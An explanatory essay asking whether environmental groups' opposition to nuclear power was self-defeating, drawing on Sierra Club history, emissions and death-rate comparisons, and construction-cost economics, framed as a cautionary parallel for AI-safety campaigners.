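# Environmentalist opposition to nuclear power as a self-defeating commitment, and the parallel with AI safety

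## What does it mean to say that opposing nuclear power was self-defeating?

Nuclear power is electricity generated from the heat released when atoms, usually of uranium, split. Reactors supplied about 9 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, down from a peak of 17 per cent in 1996, according to *Climate and environmental impact of nuclear power* (Pistner, Englert and colleagues, 2026), a study for the German Environment Agency. Citizens' groups have opposed nuclear power for about as long as companies have sold it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of why some countries rejected nuclear power, dates the American movement to the early 1960s, when local protests stopped a planned plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. Major environmental organisations joined the opposition in the 1970s, and several still oppose nuclear power today.

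Critics of the campaigns against nuclear power say that the campaigns stopped companies from building reactors and pushed governments to close others, that power companies burned coal and gas instead, and that the environmental movement thereby added to the carbon emissions it now fights. The story has become a warning for campaigners who worry about artificial intelligence. Some of them oppose open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Others want a pause in developing the most capable systems, whether by one company, one country or all of them. The warning has little force if the nuclear story is false, and that story consists of a series of five claims.

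### The claim, link by link

1. Environmental groups opposed nuclear power.
2. Their opposition reduced the amount of electricity that reactors produced.
3. Fossil fuels filled the gap.
4. The extra burning harmed an aim that the groups themselves held.
5. The groups kept their position after they could have known about the harm.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. A group may have opposed one badly sited plant rather than nuclear power itself. Builders may have given up because of cost, with protest playing only a minor part. AI Impacts attributes much of the rise in American construction costs to tightening safety rules, but is unsure whether activists deliberately brought that about. Wind farms may have replaced the missing power, or lower demand may have made it unnecessary. The harm may have been to something the groups never committed to protecting, such as household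 bills. And a group may have changed its mind as soon as the evidence came in.

Because the uncertainties compound, someone who thinks each link is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole chain at about 33 per cent. The size of the effect also matters, since the wording above covers both a campaign that delayed three reactors and one that prevented three hundred.

### Self-defeating, or only costly?

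A position is self-defeating if acting on it sets back the aim its holders adopted it to serve. Suppose a campaign removes the risk of a reactor accident, as it set out to do, but raises electricity bills by 5 per cent. Bill payers may resent the increase, but the campaign was not self-defeating, because it achieved its aim.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the moral philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) calls a theory indirectly self-defeating for someone when, if they try to achieve the aims it gives them, those aims "will be, on the whole, worse achieved". He asks whether a theory is self-defeating for certain people during certain periods. That restriction is useful here because opposing reactors could have been harmless in one country and decade and self-defeating in another.

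Parfit also sets aside some cases as uninteresting. Someone who steals whenever he thinks he will get away with it, and keeps getting caught, harms his own interests, but the fault lies in his judgement, not in his aim of looking after himself. The charge against opposing nuclear power is mostly of this kind. If all five links hold, they show that environmental groups chose a bad way to pursue a clean environment, which is no reason to give up that aim.

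Whether opposing nuclear power was self-defeating depends on what its opponents were trying to achieve. If they only wanted to prevent reactor accidents and radioactive waste, closing reactors served that aim well, whatever the power companies burned afterwards. But if the aim was to protect people and nature from the harm that power stations do, coal smoke counts against the campaign from the start, and carbon counts from the time people understood its effects. The broader description seems fairer for organisations that call themselves environmental, but they also had aims that emissions totals don't measure, such as limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Parfit's "on the whole" leaves room for a position that damages one aim and serves another.

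Opposition can also defeat itself collectively. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?*, summarises Parfit's collective case as one in which everyone's aims would suffer if everyone followed the theory. Suppose twenty towns each want clean air and no reactor next door. Each town blocks its own reactor, the region builds coal plants instead, and all twenty breathe the smoke. Each town could still truthfully say that its own campaign made little difference to the air.

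### A stock argument against reformers

People accuse almost every reform of being self-defeating, which is a reason to be wary of the accusation before looking at any evidence. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) wrote about the "perverse effect", the thesis that a reform "only serves to exacerbate the condition one wishes to remedy" (his later wording, reproduced in *Reactionary rhetoric*). In a 1991 book he set it beside two other standard objections, futility and jeopardy. The futility objection is that a reform will not even dent the problem, and the jeopardy objection is that it will endanger some other goal, such as liberty or economic growth (as summarised in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, 2022). Hirschman thought the right was especially fond of all three, though the left uses them too.

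A clichéd argument can still be correct, but its neatness is not evidence for it, and each case needs its own measurements. Hirschman's labels also help to separate the claims in the nuclear dispute. "The protests raised emissions" is a perversity claim. "The protests made electricity more expensive" is a jeopardy claim, and would show only that the position had a drawback, not that it was self-defeating. "Economics killed nuclear power, not protesters" is a futility claim, which the movement's defenders tend to make. The first and last claims contradict each other. A critic who thinks reactors would have failed on price anyway cannot consistently blame the protesters for the coal, and a group that takes credit for stopping a plant cannot also say that the plant would have failed without the protests.

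Opponents of nuclear power also have a perversity argument. Pistner and colleagues point out that if a country relies on a new reactor and the project fails, it may have no time to build another and have to keep old fossil plants running. By this argument, supporters of reactors risk adding carbon, but the argument needs as much evidence as the one made against opponents.

### What people could have known, and when

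In the early 1970s, campaigners opposed nuclear power chiefly because of radiation, accidents and weapons, and climate change was not their main concern. Somebody who preferred a coal plant to a reactor in 1973 may have caused a great deal of warming, but it would be odd to call that a blunder given what was known then. People already knew that dirty air caused illness, and the US Congress had passed a Clean Air Act in 1970. Even so, campaigners lacked the comparison between coal and nuclear deaths that now makes their choice look so bad. The coal death rates that writers commonly quote come from a 2007 paper, and the decades of reactor operation on which nuclear power's good record rests had barely begun.

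So the first four links can make a position self-defeating in its effects without anyone having been foolish. Blame enters with the fifth. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, in 1988. After that, a group that still preferred closing reactors needed to explain how to replace their power without adding carbon emissions. Cheap wind and solar power later offered an answer, at least for groups opposing new plants. The charge of persisting in a visible mistake is therefore easiest to make for the years in between.

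### Emissions and deaths per unit of electricity

Inside a reactor, neutrons split uranium nuclei. Each split releases heat and more neutrons, which split more nuclei, and operators keep this chain reaction at a steady rate. The heat boils water, and the steam turns a turbine that drives a generator, much as in a coal plant. But a reactor burns nothing, so the carbon emissions from nuclear electricity come from mining and enriching uranium, producing the plant's concrete and steel, and dealing with the waste.

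A life-cycle assessment adds up all such emissions and divides them by the electricity produced. The emission figures below come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE 2022). They are in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, which counts methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The death rates cover accidents and air pollution, and come from Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

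| Source | Emissions (g per kWh) | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 751–1,095 | 24.6 |
| Gas | 403–513 | about 3 |
| Solar panels | 8–83 | 0.02 |
| Wind, onshore | 7.8–16 | 0.04 |
| Wind, offshore | 12–23 | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 5.1–6.4 | 0.03 |

The nuclear emission figure is at the low end of the literature, and UNECE updated its nuclear data with the support of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. Pistner and colleagues at the Öko-Institut, a research institute that grew out of the German anti-nuclear movement, find that 5 to 15 grams is typical, with a few cases as high as 21. *The greenhouse gas emissions of nuclear energy*, an assessment of one European reactor design, gives results from about 17 to 35 grams, depending on the accounting method. Even 35 grams is less than a tenth of the lowest figure for gas. The choice between these estimates affects almost nothing except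 whether nuclear power ranks above or below wind. UNECE left storage and extra grid connections out of its comparison, which somewhat understates the emissions of wind and solar.

Deaths are harder to count. Our World in Data calculates the rate for nuclear power by adding 433 deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident to 2,314 from Fukushima in 2011, then dividing by all the nuclear electricity the world produced from 1965 to 2021. Most of the Fukushima deaths were due to the evacuation, not radiation. The Chernobyl number is debatable, but even if it were a hundred times higher, the nuclear rate would be only about 0.5 deaths per terawatt-hour, a sixth of the rate for gas. The coal rate is probably too low, because it rests on European plants with good pollution controls and on older medical research. Our World in Data estimates that the true global average for coal could be between 93 and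 224 deaths per terawatt-hour.

A better objection to the death rates is that they leave out other harms and risks. Pistner and colleagues count about 500,000 people evacuated after the two accidents and a strictly controlled zone of 2,800 square kilometres around Chernobyl. They add that enrichment and reprocessing plants can serve weapons programmes. A person could accept every death rate above and still reasonably fear reactors more than gas turbines. It would be difficult to defend preferring coal on the same grounds, because coal kills people every year without any accident.

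### One reactor, three replacements

A 1-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time, as American plants do, makes about 7,900 gigawatt-hours a year (1 × 8,760 hours × 0.9), enough for some 1.2 million Europeans. Its life-cycle emissions on the UNECE figures are 40,000 to 50,000 tonnes a year, and its expected death toll is 0.24 a year, or about one death every four years. Suppose the reactor closes, or never opens, and something else has to produce the same electricity.

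- **Coal** would emit 5.9 to 8.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year and kill about 194 people. At the higher death rates that Our World in Data thinks possible, the toll would be roughly 730 to 1,770.
- **Gas** would emit 3.2 to 4.0 million tonnes and kill about 24 people.
- **Wind and solar**, half onshore turbines and half panels, would emit 0.06 to 0.39 million tonnes, with the same expected death toll as the reactor.

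The extra emissions therefore depend almost entirely on how much of the replacement power comes from fossil fuels. If wind and solar covered four fifths of the gap and coal covered the rest, the extra emissions would still be 1.2 to 2.0 million tonnes a year, mostly from the coal.

To work out what replaced a closed reactor, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened had it stayed open. Suppose a government closes a reactor and new wind farms make up the output exactly. If the wind farms were coming anyway, they would have displaced coal had the reactor stayed open, so the closure added the full 5.9 to 8.6 million tonnes of carbon emissions. If the government built them only because it was closing the reactor, the closure added almost none. The electricity statistics could look identical in both cases, so knowing what a country built next isn't enough to tell what replaced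 the reactor.

Cost complicates the comparison in the other direction. Pistner and colleagues put electricity from new European reactors at 15.0 to 19.2 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, including construction, operation and dismantling, against an average of 4.2 cents for European onshore wind. At those prices, the money spent on a new reactor would buy around four times as much electricity from wind, not counting the cost of backup power for calm weather. An opponent who wants to spend the money on wind instead has a serious climate argument. That argument is much weaker for shutting a reactor that already works. AI Impacts quotes an American estimate of $29 per megawatt-hour for keeping existing plants running, against $129 to $198 for new ones and $26 to $54 for onshore wind.

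## How did environmental groups come to oppose nuclear power?

The Sierra Club, an American conservation group founded in 1892, supported nuclear power in the 1950s. Its members wanted to keep dams out of wild canyons, but dam builders could argue that the electricity had to come from somewhere. When David Brower, the club's executive director from 1952, fought a dam at Echo Park, on the Colorado–Utah border, he proposed building reactors instead. Conservationists of that period who welcomed nuclear plants usually did so to protect wild rivers, according to *Diablo Canyon, California* (Wills, 2000), a history of the most disputed site. Two disputes over the Californian coast led the club to oppose new reactors in general in 1974 and to call for the closure of working ones in 1979.

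### Bodega Bay, 1958 to 1964

In 1958 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large Californian utility, set out to buy land for a power station on Bodega Head, a granite peninsula 50 miles north of San Francisco. That summer the Sierra Club's board urged the state to acquire the headland, which state officials had already considered for a park. The directors objected to any power station on such a beautiful site, and did not know what kind PG&E planned. The company refused to say whether it would be coal-fired or nuclear, and announced a reactor only in 1961, as the historian Thomas Wellock (1992) recounts in *Battle for Bodega Bay*.

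The club did little about it, and sent nobody to the first state hearings in early 1962. That May it did send people, including David Pesonen, a young staff member who thought that arguments about scenery would never defeat PG&E but that arguments about reactor safety might. The directors rejected this approach. Many were professors, doctors and lawyers who were used to trusting government experts, and one of them, Richard Leonard, considered Pesonen an "extremist". In 1963 the board restated its old position that power plants were a menace only on shorelines of high scenic value.

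Harold Bradley, a former club president, had cited the promise of atomic power in arguing against dams, and he had believed in it. He asked Brower how strong that argument would sound against the next dam if the club now called reactors dangerous. Brower replied in January 1963 that the safety problems meant the country should "give coal a good try first".

Pesonen left the staff and built a separate organisation, which had nearly 2,000 members by the end of 1963. It warned dairy farmers that radioactive material could settle on grass and pass into milk, as it had after a reactor fire at Windscale, in England, in 1957. Local creameries paid its legal bills. Doris Sloan, who led the campaign in the county, later told Wellock that most residents cared about safety, not politics, and that to rouse people "you use the most emotional issue you can find". Critics who think that campaigners manufactured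 the fear can cite her remark, but the campaign stopped a reactor that PG&E should not have put there. In August 1963 a geologist whom Pesonen had hired found an earthquake fault running through the pit dug for the reactor. Government geologists also judged the site unsuitable, and in October 1964 even the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of civilian reactors, advised against building there. PG&E cancelled the plant within days.

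### Diablo Canyon and the club's split

PG&E did not want to repeat the experience. It planned to triple its generating capacity within a decade and thought two thirds of the total had to be nuclear. That meant building reactors at seven to ten new sites, mostly by the sea. So when it bought part of the Nipomo Dunes, in southern San Luis Obispo County, it approached conservationists first. Schrepfer (1992), in *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985*, traces the talks through the Sierra Club's minutes and letters. William Siri, the club's president, was a biophysicist who studied radiation and considered reactors safe and necessary. He and a few allies agreed that PG&E would give up the dunes if the club accepted a reactor at Diablo Canyon, farther north along the coast.

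The board approved the swap in May 1966 by nine votes to one, with two abstentions. Siri and Kathy Jackson, a local club leader, had described the canyon as a "treeless slot". Jackson then admitted to Siri that she had only walked along the shore at its mouth, and Siri had seen the area only from the air. Martin Litton, a director who had missed the meeting, came back with photographs of huge live oaks and of tide pools full of abalone. Frederick Eissler, a schoolteacher who cast the only vote against the swap, objected to the reactors themselves. He thought they were dangerous and wanted the club to adopt a policy on them, which it did not have.

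Litton and Eissler won Brower over, and they forced a membership vote in April 1967. They had wanted to ask members whether Diablo Canyon should stay unaltered while the state planned its coastline, but the board rewrote the question to ask whether to reaffirm the protection of Nipomo Dunes with Diablo Canyon as "a satisfactory alternative site". The board won by 11,341 votes to 5,225. Brower's allies took control of the board in 1968 and reversed the policy that December. In April 1969 the members overruled them by about three to one and rejected Brower and his allies as candidates for the board. Brower resigned the following month.

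Members never voted on nuclear power itself, so these votes don't establish whether they supported it. By 1969 they were also judging Brower's spending and his habit of acting without the board's consent, and many thought the club should keep its word to PG&E whether or not the bargain was a good one. Schrepfer concludes that the 1967 result had more to do with protecting the club's credibility than with reactors or the canyon.

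Brower then founded Friends of the Earth, which opposed reactors almost from the start. In 1971 it sponsored a meeting in France that called for a halt to new reactors and the shutdown of all existing ones until someone could prove them safe and isolate their waste for about 1,000 years. The Sierra Club did not call for closures until 1979. In 1972 its directors voted twice not to oppose nuclear power, and they stayed neutral on a California ballot measure for a five-year moratorium. They asked instead for reactors to run at lower power until the safety research was finished, and for the repeal of the federal cap on the industry's liability for accidents.

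### The resolutions of 1974 and 1979

Two events in 1972 and 1973 changed the directors' minds. The first was a long series of federal hearings on emergency cooling. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, the fuel keeps producing heat even after the chain reaction stops, and it can melt unless a backup system floods the core. The hearings revealed that the Atomic Energy Commission had based its assurances about the backup on computer models that nobody had tested in an operating plant. Then, in November 1973, newspapers reported that government geologists had found a large fault about two and a half miles offshore from the half-built reactors at Diablo Canyon. PG&E's designers had believed the nearest major fault was 20 miles away.

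The board met in San Francisco on 12 and 13 January 1974. Its energy committee, on which Siri sat, argued that every source of energy does harm and advised against supporting a moratorium. The directors overrode it. The club's magazine, the Sierra Club Bulletin (1974), printed the result the following month. The club now opposed "the licensing, construction and operation of new nuclear reactors" pending three things:

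1. national and global policies "to curb energy over-use and unnecessary economic growth";
2. solutions to the problems of reactor safety, spent fuel and the possible diversion of nuclear material to weapons;
3. regulators able to enforce those conditions.

The word "pending" made the club's opposition conditional and, in form, moderate. The club did not oppose reactors already operating or under construction, and it even stood by its acceptance of Diablo Canyon. But no utility could meet the first condition, which required governments around the world to change their economic policies, so a reader who took the text literally would have expected the opposition to last indefinitely. Engineers could at least try to meet the second. The third was partly met within a year, when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and made a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for policing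 reactors. The club's opposition did not soften, however. In February 1976 it backed Proposition 15, a California ballot measure that would have phased out existing plants unless two thirds of the legislature certified their safety and waste disposal, but voters rejected it.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and the reactor partly melted. When the club's directors met in May, they withdrew its support for Diablo Canyon, 13 years after giving it, and passed a resolution that remains on the club's policy page, *Nuclear Power*. The resolution set no conditions for ending the club's opposition. "The possibility of human failure dooms the nuclear fuel cycle to unacceptable risks," the directors wrote, and they recommended a phased closure of the commercial reactors then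 operating. A better cooling system or a waste repository could have answered the 1974 objections on safety and waste, but nothing could answer the 1979 objection, because people will always make mistakes. Taken at face value, it would also rule out large dams and chemical works, so the directors must have meant that mistakes at a reactor are worse than mistakes elsewhere. Siri had denied this. He expected a meltdown somewhere within 25 years, but believed that society would survive it and come to treat such accidents much as it treats dam failures.

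The Sierra Club probably adopted its policy against nuclear reactors in January 1974, although its own records give other dates. A resolution reaffirming the policy (Sierra Club, 2024) gives 1970 as the year of adoption. That is almost certainly wrong, because the policy text attached to the resolution is dated 1974, and a club that already opposed reactors in 1970 would hardly have voted twice in 1972 not to oppose them. The full date on the attached text, 12–13 December 1974, also looks like a mistake, because the club's magazine had reported the decision in February. The board met on 12–13 January, a weekend, as was usual for its meetings, whereas 12 December was a Thursday. The official text, which the board last amended in 2016, no longer includes the growth condition.

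The dates matter for the first step in the critics' argument. Friends of the Earth opposed nuclear power from about 1971, and the Sierra Club opposed new reactors from 1974 and operating ones from 1979. Anyone who blames the Sierra Club for a reactor that a utility abandoned in the 1960s therefore has to show that the club's defence of a particular beach was decisive.

### The reasons campaigners gave

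The public worried most about accidents and radiation. The Bodega campaign coincided with the peak of fallout from atmospheric bomb tests, and its leaflets directly compared that fallout to what a reactor might release. The comparison was loose, and people said so at the time. When Eissler asked Siri to send members an article on contamination from reactors, Siri refused, objecting that its figures came from submarines and the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State, not from power stations. He added that few members knew enough science to judge such material. He may have been right about the data, but remarks like the one about members made people distrust experts.

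That distrust became a separate reason to oppose nuclear power. At a public meeting in Sonoma County in 1962, a government spokesman told 150 residents that they were wasting their time, because it was up to the industry and the Atomic Energy Commission to decide where a reactor should go. Sloan was "outraged" and began leading the local campaign. The Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and in three disputes in a row (the Bodega fault, the untested cooling models and the fault off Diablo Canyon), official or company assurances proved less reliable than the critics' doubts. That record was a decent reason to discount the next assurance, but not to assume that every reactor was as badly sited as Bodega and Diablo Canyon.

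Brower told the Sierra Club's board in 1972 that it was immoral to create waste that would remain dangerous for half a million years. He also argued that a civilian nuclear industry spreads the materials and skills for making bombs, so more reactors would sooner or later lead to more nuclear-armed states. He came to rank this concern above all others, and said in 1977 that if campaigners failed to stop proliferation "all the rest is academic". India gave his argument some support in May 1974 when it exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor, a type of reactor the Sierra Club's board had exempted from its resolution four months earlier.

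### Cheap power and growth

Critics often claim that safety was a pretext and that environmentalists really objected to abundant energy. Some campaigners did openly object to it. At the Sonoma County meeting, the geographer Daniel Luten warned that "preparations for growth are a primary cause of growth". Brower told the club's board in September 1966 that more electricity would promote industry, increase the population and wreck the environment. A few months later, Litton said that California needed no new power plants of any kind. Other quotations need more care, such as Pesonen's "Growth is the problem", which comes from a May 1962 article about outdoor recreation, not reactors.

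The best evidence is the resolution of January 1974, in which the board put its concern about growth ahead of safety, waste and weapons. At the same meeting, in the middle of the Arab oil embargo, the directors demanded many conditions before any offshore oil exploration and opposed general leasing of federal land for oil shale. They were trying to restrain several kinds of energy supply, which suggests that they had not singled out nuclear power. Ordinary members seem to have cared less about growth. In a survey that the club published in 1979, they backed the 1974 policy by 69 per cent to 27. As worded in the survey, the policy made new plants wait for answers on waste, safety and sabotage, and did not mention growth.

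The argument is roughly that utilities make their own forecasts of rising demand come true. Once a utility has built plants to meet the forecast, it has power to sell, so it keeps prices low and encourages people to use more. Without the plants, much of the demand would never appear. Siri thought this was fantasy, and told the board that nothing short of a worldwide disaster would alter the country's growing need for power. PG&E expected the average home in its area to use 62 per cent more electricity in 1975 than in 1965, and the population it served to grow by more than a third, which together would have more than doubled household demand. Siri turned out to be too confident, as national demand had flattened by the early 1980s. Schrepfer lists this among the reasons utilities stopped building reactors.

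Still, the growth argument supports a campaign against reactors only if something also stops the utility from building a coal plant instead. Otherwise the growth happens anyway, and the coal plant pollutes the air. Litton's position was consistent because he wanted neither. A group that fought reactors harder than coal plants was relying on something else to keep demand low.

### What they proposed instead

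Most campaigners wanted the country to waste less energy and develop solar power, and accepted that it would burn more coal in the meantime. Brock Evans, the Sierra Club's Washington representative, wrote in the same issue of the Bulletin that "everybody knew that we were going to have to rely much more on coal". He was pleased that the Senate had nevertheless passed a tough strip-mining bill. Michael McCloskey, who had succeeded Brower, complained that American companies claimed they couldn't remove sulphur from their chimney gases when Japanese plants were already doing it. Their policy was to clean up coal, which would have saved many lives, but removing sulphur doesn't reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

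Amory Lovins, a physicist who represented Friends of the Earth in Britain, turned these preferences into a plan. In "Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 1976, he described two futures for the United States. On the "hard path", the country would keep building large coal and nuclear stations to meet ever-rising demand. On the "soft path", it would use energy far more efficiently, and small renewable sources would gradually take over, supplying nearly all its energy by about 2025. Fossil fuels would cover the gap until then. Lovins accepted a temporary expansion of coal mining, to less than twice its existing level, and wanted plants to burn the coal in cleaner furnaces.

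Critics who say that the anti-nuclear movement chose coal can therefore point to its most influential plan, which included more coal for some decades. Lovins's defenders can reply that the hard path he opposed involved far more coal than his soft one, and that he cited carbon dioxide as a reason to avoid it. He warned that burning coal on that scale would double the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide early in the twenty-first century. On paper, his plan was better for the climate than the official forecasts of the day, but it depended on efficiency and renewables arriving on time. Campaigners could block a reactor with a lawsuit or a vote, whereas the soft path needed millions of households and firms to change their equipment. If campaigners stopped the reactors and the equipment changed slowly, coal was the obvious fuel for utilities to burn.

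### From Wyhl to the German Greens

German opposition also began in a particular place, Wyhl, in the far south-west of West Germany, where people from the surrounding wine villages occupied the site of a planned reactor in February 1975. The growers feared that steam from its cooling towers would shade their vineyards, and students from nearby Freiburg joined them. They held the site for about nine months, and the reactor was never built. Schrepfer notes that the Abalone Alliance, the Californian protest network that tried to occupy the Diablo Canyon plant in 1977, modelled its methods on the Wyhl protest. Diablo Canyon still began commercial operation in 1985.

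In West Germany the protests spread to other sites. Because all the main parties in parliament supported nuclear power, its opponents began running candidates on local lists in 1977. In January 1980 many of these lists joined with peace campaigners and other groups to found a national party, the Greens, which entered the federal parliament in 1983. Closing reactors was one of the reasons the party existed. The Sierra Club, by contrast, had existed for 82 years before it opposed a reactor on principle, and could in theory have dropped the policy and gone back to protecting canyons.

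## Did the opposition reduce the number of reactors built?

American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to a Time article of the period, *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. By 1983 they had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45 per cent of the nuclear capacity they had ordered, by the count in Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*. The anti-nuclear movement grew in those years, but so did interest rates and doubts about how much electricity the country would need. Opponents stopped some plants and made others more expensive, but most of the cancelled orders would probably have failed anyway, because utilities had planned for demand that never came.

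### How protest makes a reactor more expensive

Opponents rarely stop a reactor outright. More often they delay it through hearings or the courts. In the United States, only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, but *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson, 2019) describes how opponents of Diablo Canyon could also intervene through state bodies such as California's Public Utilities Commission. The plant opened about a decade later than first projected. *Atomic Energy 1945-1985* (Lanouette) puts its construction at 17 years and $5.6 billion.

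A lawsuit can also change the rules for every builder. In 1971 a citizens' group fighting a plant at Calvert Cliffs, in Maryland, persuaded a federal appeals court that the Atomic Energy Commission was not complying with a new environmental law. The Commission had to rewrite its licensing procedures. Citing earlier research, the political scientist Roger Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026) that this affected 88 reactors in planning, construction or licensing. Between 1971 and 1978 the number of federal guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 to 143, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it. Frequent rule changes also stop builders from lowering their costs with practice, because each plant differs from the last.

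Investors notice when opposition stops a plant. The Shoreham plant on Long Island took 12 years and $4.2 billion to build, but the county government refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the plant never entered commercial operation. A bank that had watched Shoreham might charge the next utility more for its loan or refuse to lend. Statistics on construction costs leave out reactors that utilities never ordered because of financing, so they may understate the effect of opposition.

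### What a five-year delay costs

Suppose a utility builds a 1-gigawatt reactor that costs $5 billion before interest. It borrows $1 billion at the start of each year for five years, at 8 per cent. When the reactor opens at the end of the fifth year, the first billion has grown to $1.47 billion, the last to $1.08 billion, and the total debt to $6.3 billion. If a dispute over the operating licence then keeps the finished plant idle for five years, the debt grows by 47 per cent, to $9.3 billion. Repaying the extra $3.0 billion over 30 years would add a little over 3 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour.

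The table repeats the sums at 15 per cent interest, and for a builder who spreads the same spending evenly over ten years.

| Debt when the reactor opens | At 8% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Built in five years, opens on time | $6.3 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Built slowly over ten years | $7.8 billion | $11.7 billion |
| Built in five years, then idle for five | $9.3 billion | $15.6 billion |

The overnight cost is $5 billion in every case, so comparing only overnight costs would miss the effect of the delay. Keeping the finished plant idle costs $3.0 billion at the lower interest rate and $7.8 billion at the higher one, so much of the added cost could be attributed to either the protesters' delay or the central banks' high rates. Lenders charge high rates partly to make up for inflation, so the real difference is smaller than the one in the table, but the utility still has to raise the full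 amount in cash.

Objections cost a builder much less if they come before the builder starts borrowing. Yonggwang County, in South Korea, cancelled the permits for construction due to begin in December 1995, according to a trade account that Benson quotes. Work on two reactors there began in 1997, and by Pielke's figures they had the lowest overnight cost of any reactors in the country.

### State politics and construction costs

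If protest raises costs, it should do so most where local opponents have the most power, and more for reactors than for plants that few people oppose. Benson, of the University of California, Irvine, tested this with a database of 1,340 power plants of all kinds. He scored countries on democracy and regional autonomy, then compared construction times and overnight costs (construction costs excluding interest), adjusting for national income, plant size and technology. In the most democratic countries, a one-standard-deviation increase in regional autonomy was associated with nuclear costs about a third higher. Coal plants and dams also cost more where regions had more autonomy, but oil and gas plants did not.

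That pattern fits local opposition, since people tend to object to reactors, coal plants and dams. But these are also huge, complicated projects, and Benson concedes that decentralised countries may be worse at managing them. He also found that autonomy raised the cost of wind and solar farms in imperfect democracies and slightly lowered it in full ones, which his theory does not explain.

His comparison of American states avoids some of these problems. It covers 116 coal plants and about as many reactors, mostly begun in the 1960s and 1970s, when campaigners fought reactors much harder than coal. In states whose policies were one standard deviation more liberal, reactors cost about 21 per cent more and took about 8 per cent longer to build. Coal plants in those states cost 3 per cent more and took 4 per cent longer, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Reactors also cost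 more in states where more people said in a 1973 survey that the government spent too little on the environment.

This is still only a correlation. Benson acknowledges that he did not measure opposition to individual plants. Liberal states tend to be expensive places to build anything, and when he adjusted for the cost of living, the estimates barely changed in size but many became only marginally significant. His coal plants were all complete before 1978, whereas many of the reactors were still under construction after the Three Mile Island accident. His closest measure of organised campaigning, the number of environmental groups registered in a state, had no clear relationship with cost.

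The contrast between coal and nuclear is also uncertain, because the estimate for coal is so imprecise that the true effect of state politics could have been the same for both. Benson's results moderately support the idea that politics made reactors more expensive, but give weaker support to the idea that it affected reactors more than coal plants.

### Orders that failed before Three Mile Island

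Utilities later cancelled every American reactor they had ordered after 1973. The energy researchers Koomey and Hultman (2011) report in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that about 40 per cent of all cancellations came before the accident. They give more weight to slowing growth in demand than to the accident. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, but by only about 3 per cent from the late 1970s. Over a ten-year planning period, demand would double at the old rate but rise by only a third at the new one.

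Utilities normally keep 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at the busiest hour. Their margin reached 35 per cent in 1975 and stayed between 30 and 41 per cent until at least 1984, so many of them had little use for another power station of any kind. Official forecasts had been far too high. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that by 2016 the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors. According to Scientific American's 2016 article *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, about 500 would have been enough to supply the country's average consumption that year.

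Reactors also became harder to finance. Interest rates peaked at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981, which hurt reactors more than plants that cost less to build and more to fuel. A 1978 law helped independent companies sell power in competition with the utilities. Investors in competitive markets had to bear the risk of cost overruns themselves, unlike utilities that could pass the overruns on to their customers.

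The case that interest rates reduced reactor construction is weaker outside the United States. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) analysed construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that energy consumption mattered, but that interest rates, inflation and national income had no significant effect. An international average may still hide an effect of interest rates on American utilities, many of which borrowed privately.

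Koomey and Hultman were arguing against people who blame Three Mile Island. Their figures are weaker evidence against blaming the protesters, who were active well before the accident. American reactors took about seven years to build in 1970 and about twelve by the end of the decade, an increase that Time attributed to safety and environmental concerns. Slower growth in demand explains why utilities needed fewer plants, but not which ones they cancelled. A utility that had ordered a reactor and a coal plant but needed only one had good reason to cancel the one that opponents would delay. Opposition could therefore have led utilities to build fewer reactors even where it had little effect on how much total capacity they built.

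### Safety rules and bad management

The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 made reactors already under construction slower and more expensive to build. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors that were unfinished at the time of the accident and completed later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones, and took 2.2 times as long. Overnight costs exclude interest, so builders must have done more work, or done it less efficiently.

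Both seem to have happened. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that 72 per cent of the increase in the cost of a standard American design between 1976 and 1987 was in indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than in equipment or the labour of installing it. Pielke treats this mostly as a consequence of regulation. The government account that the paper cites begins with the spread of new safety rules, but it also lists inadequate time for engineering before construction, and low morale.

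They looked more closely at the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor. Interruptions by safety staff accounted for roughly 30 per cent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017, and design changes for about another 30 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent or so came from falling productivity that no rule had directly required. In one set of interviews, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mostly because tools or materials were missing, work areas were overcrowded or crews had clashing schedules. These proportions may not hold for a whole plant, since the direct costs of the containment building are only 3 to 4 per cent of the total. Changing rules may also have reduced productivity in ways the researchers could not measure separately.

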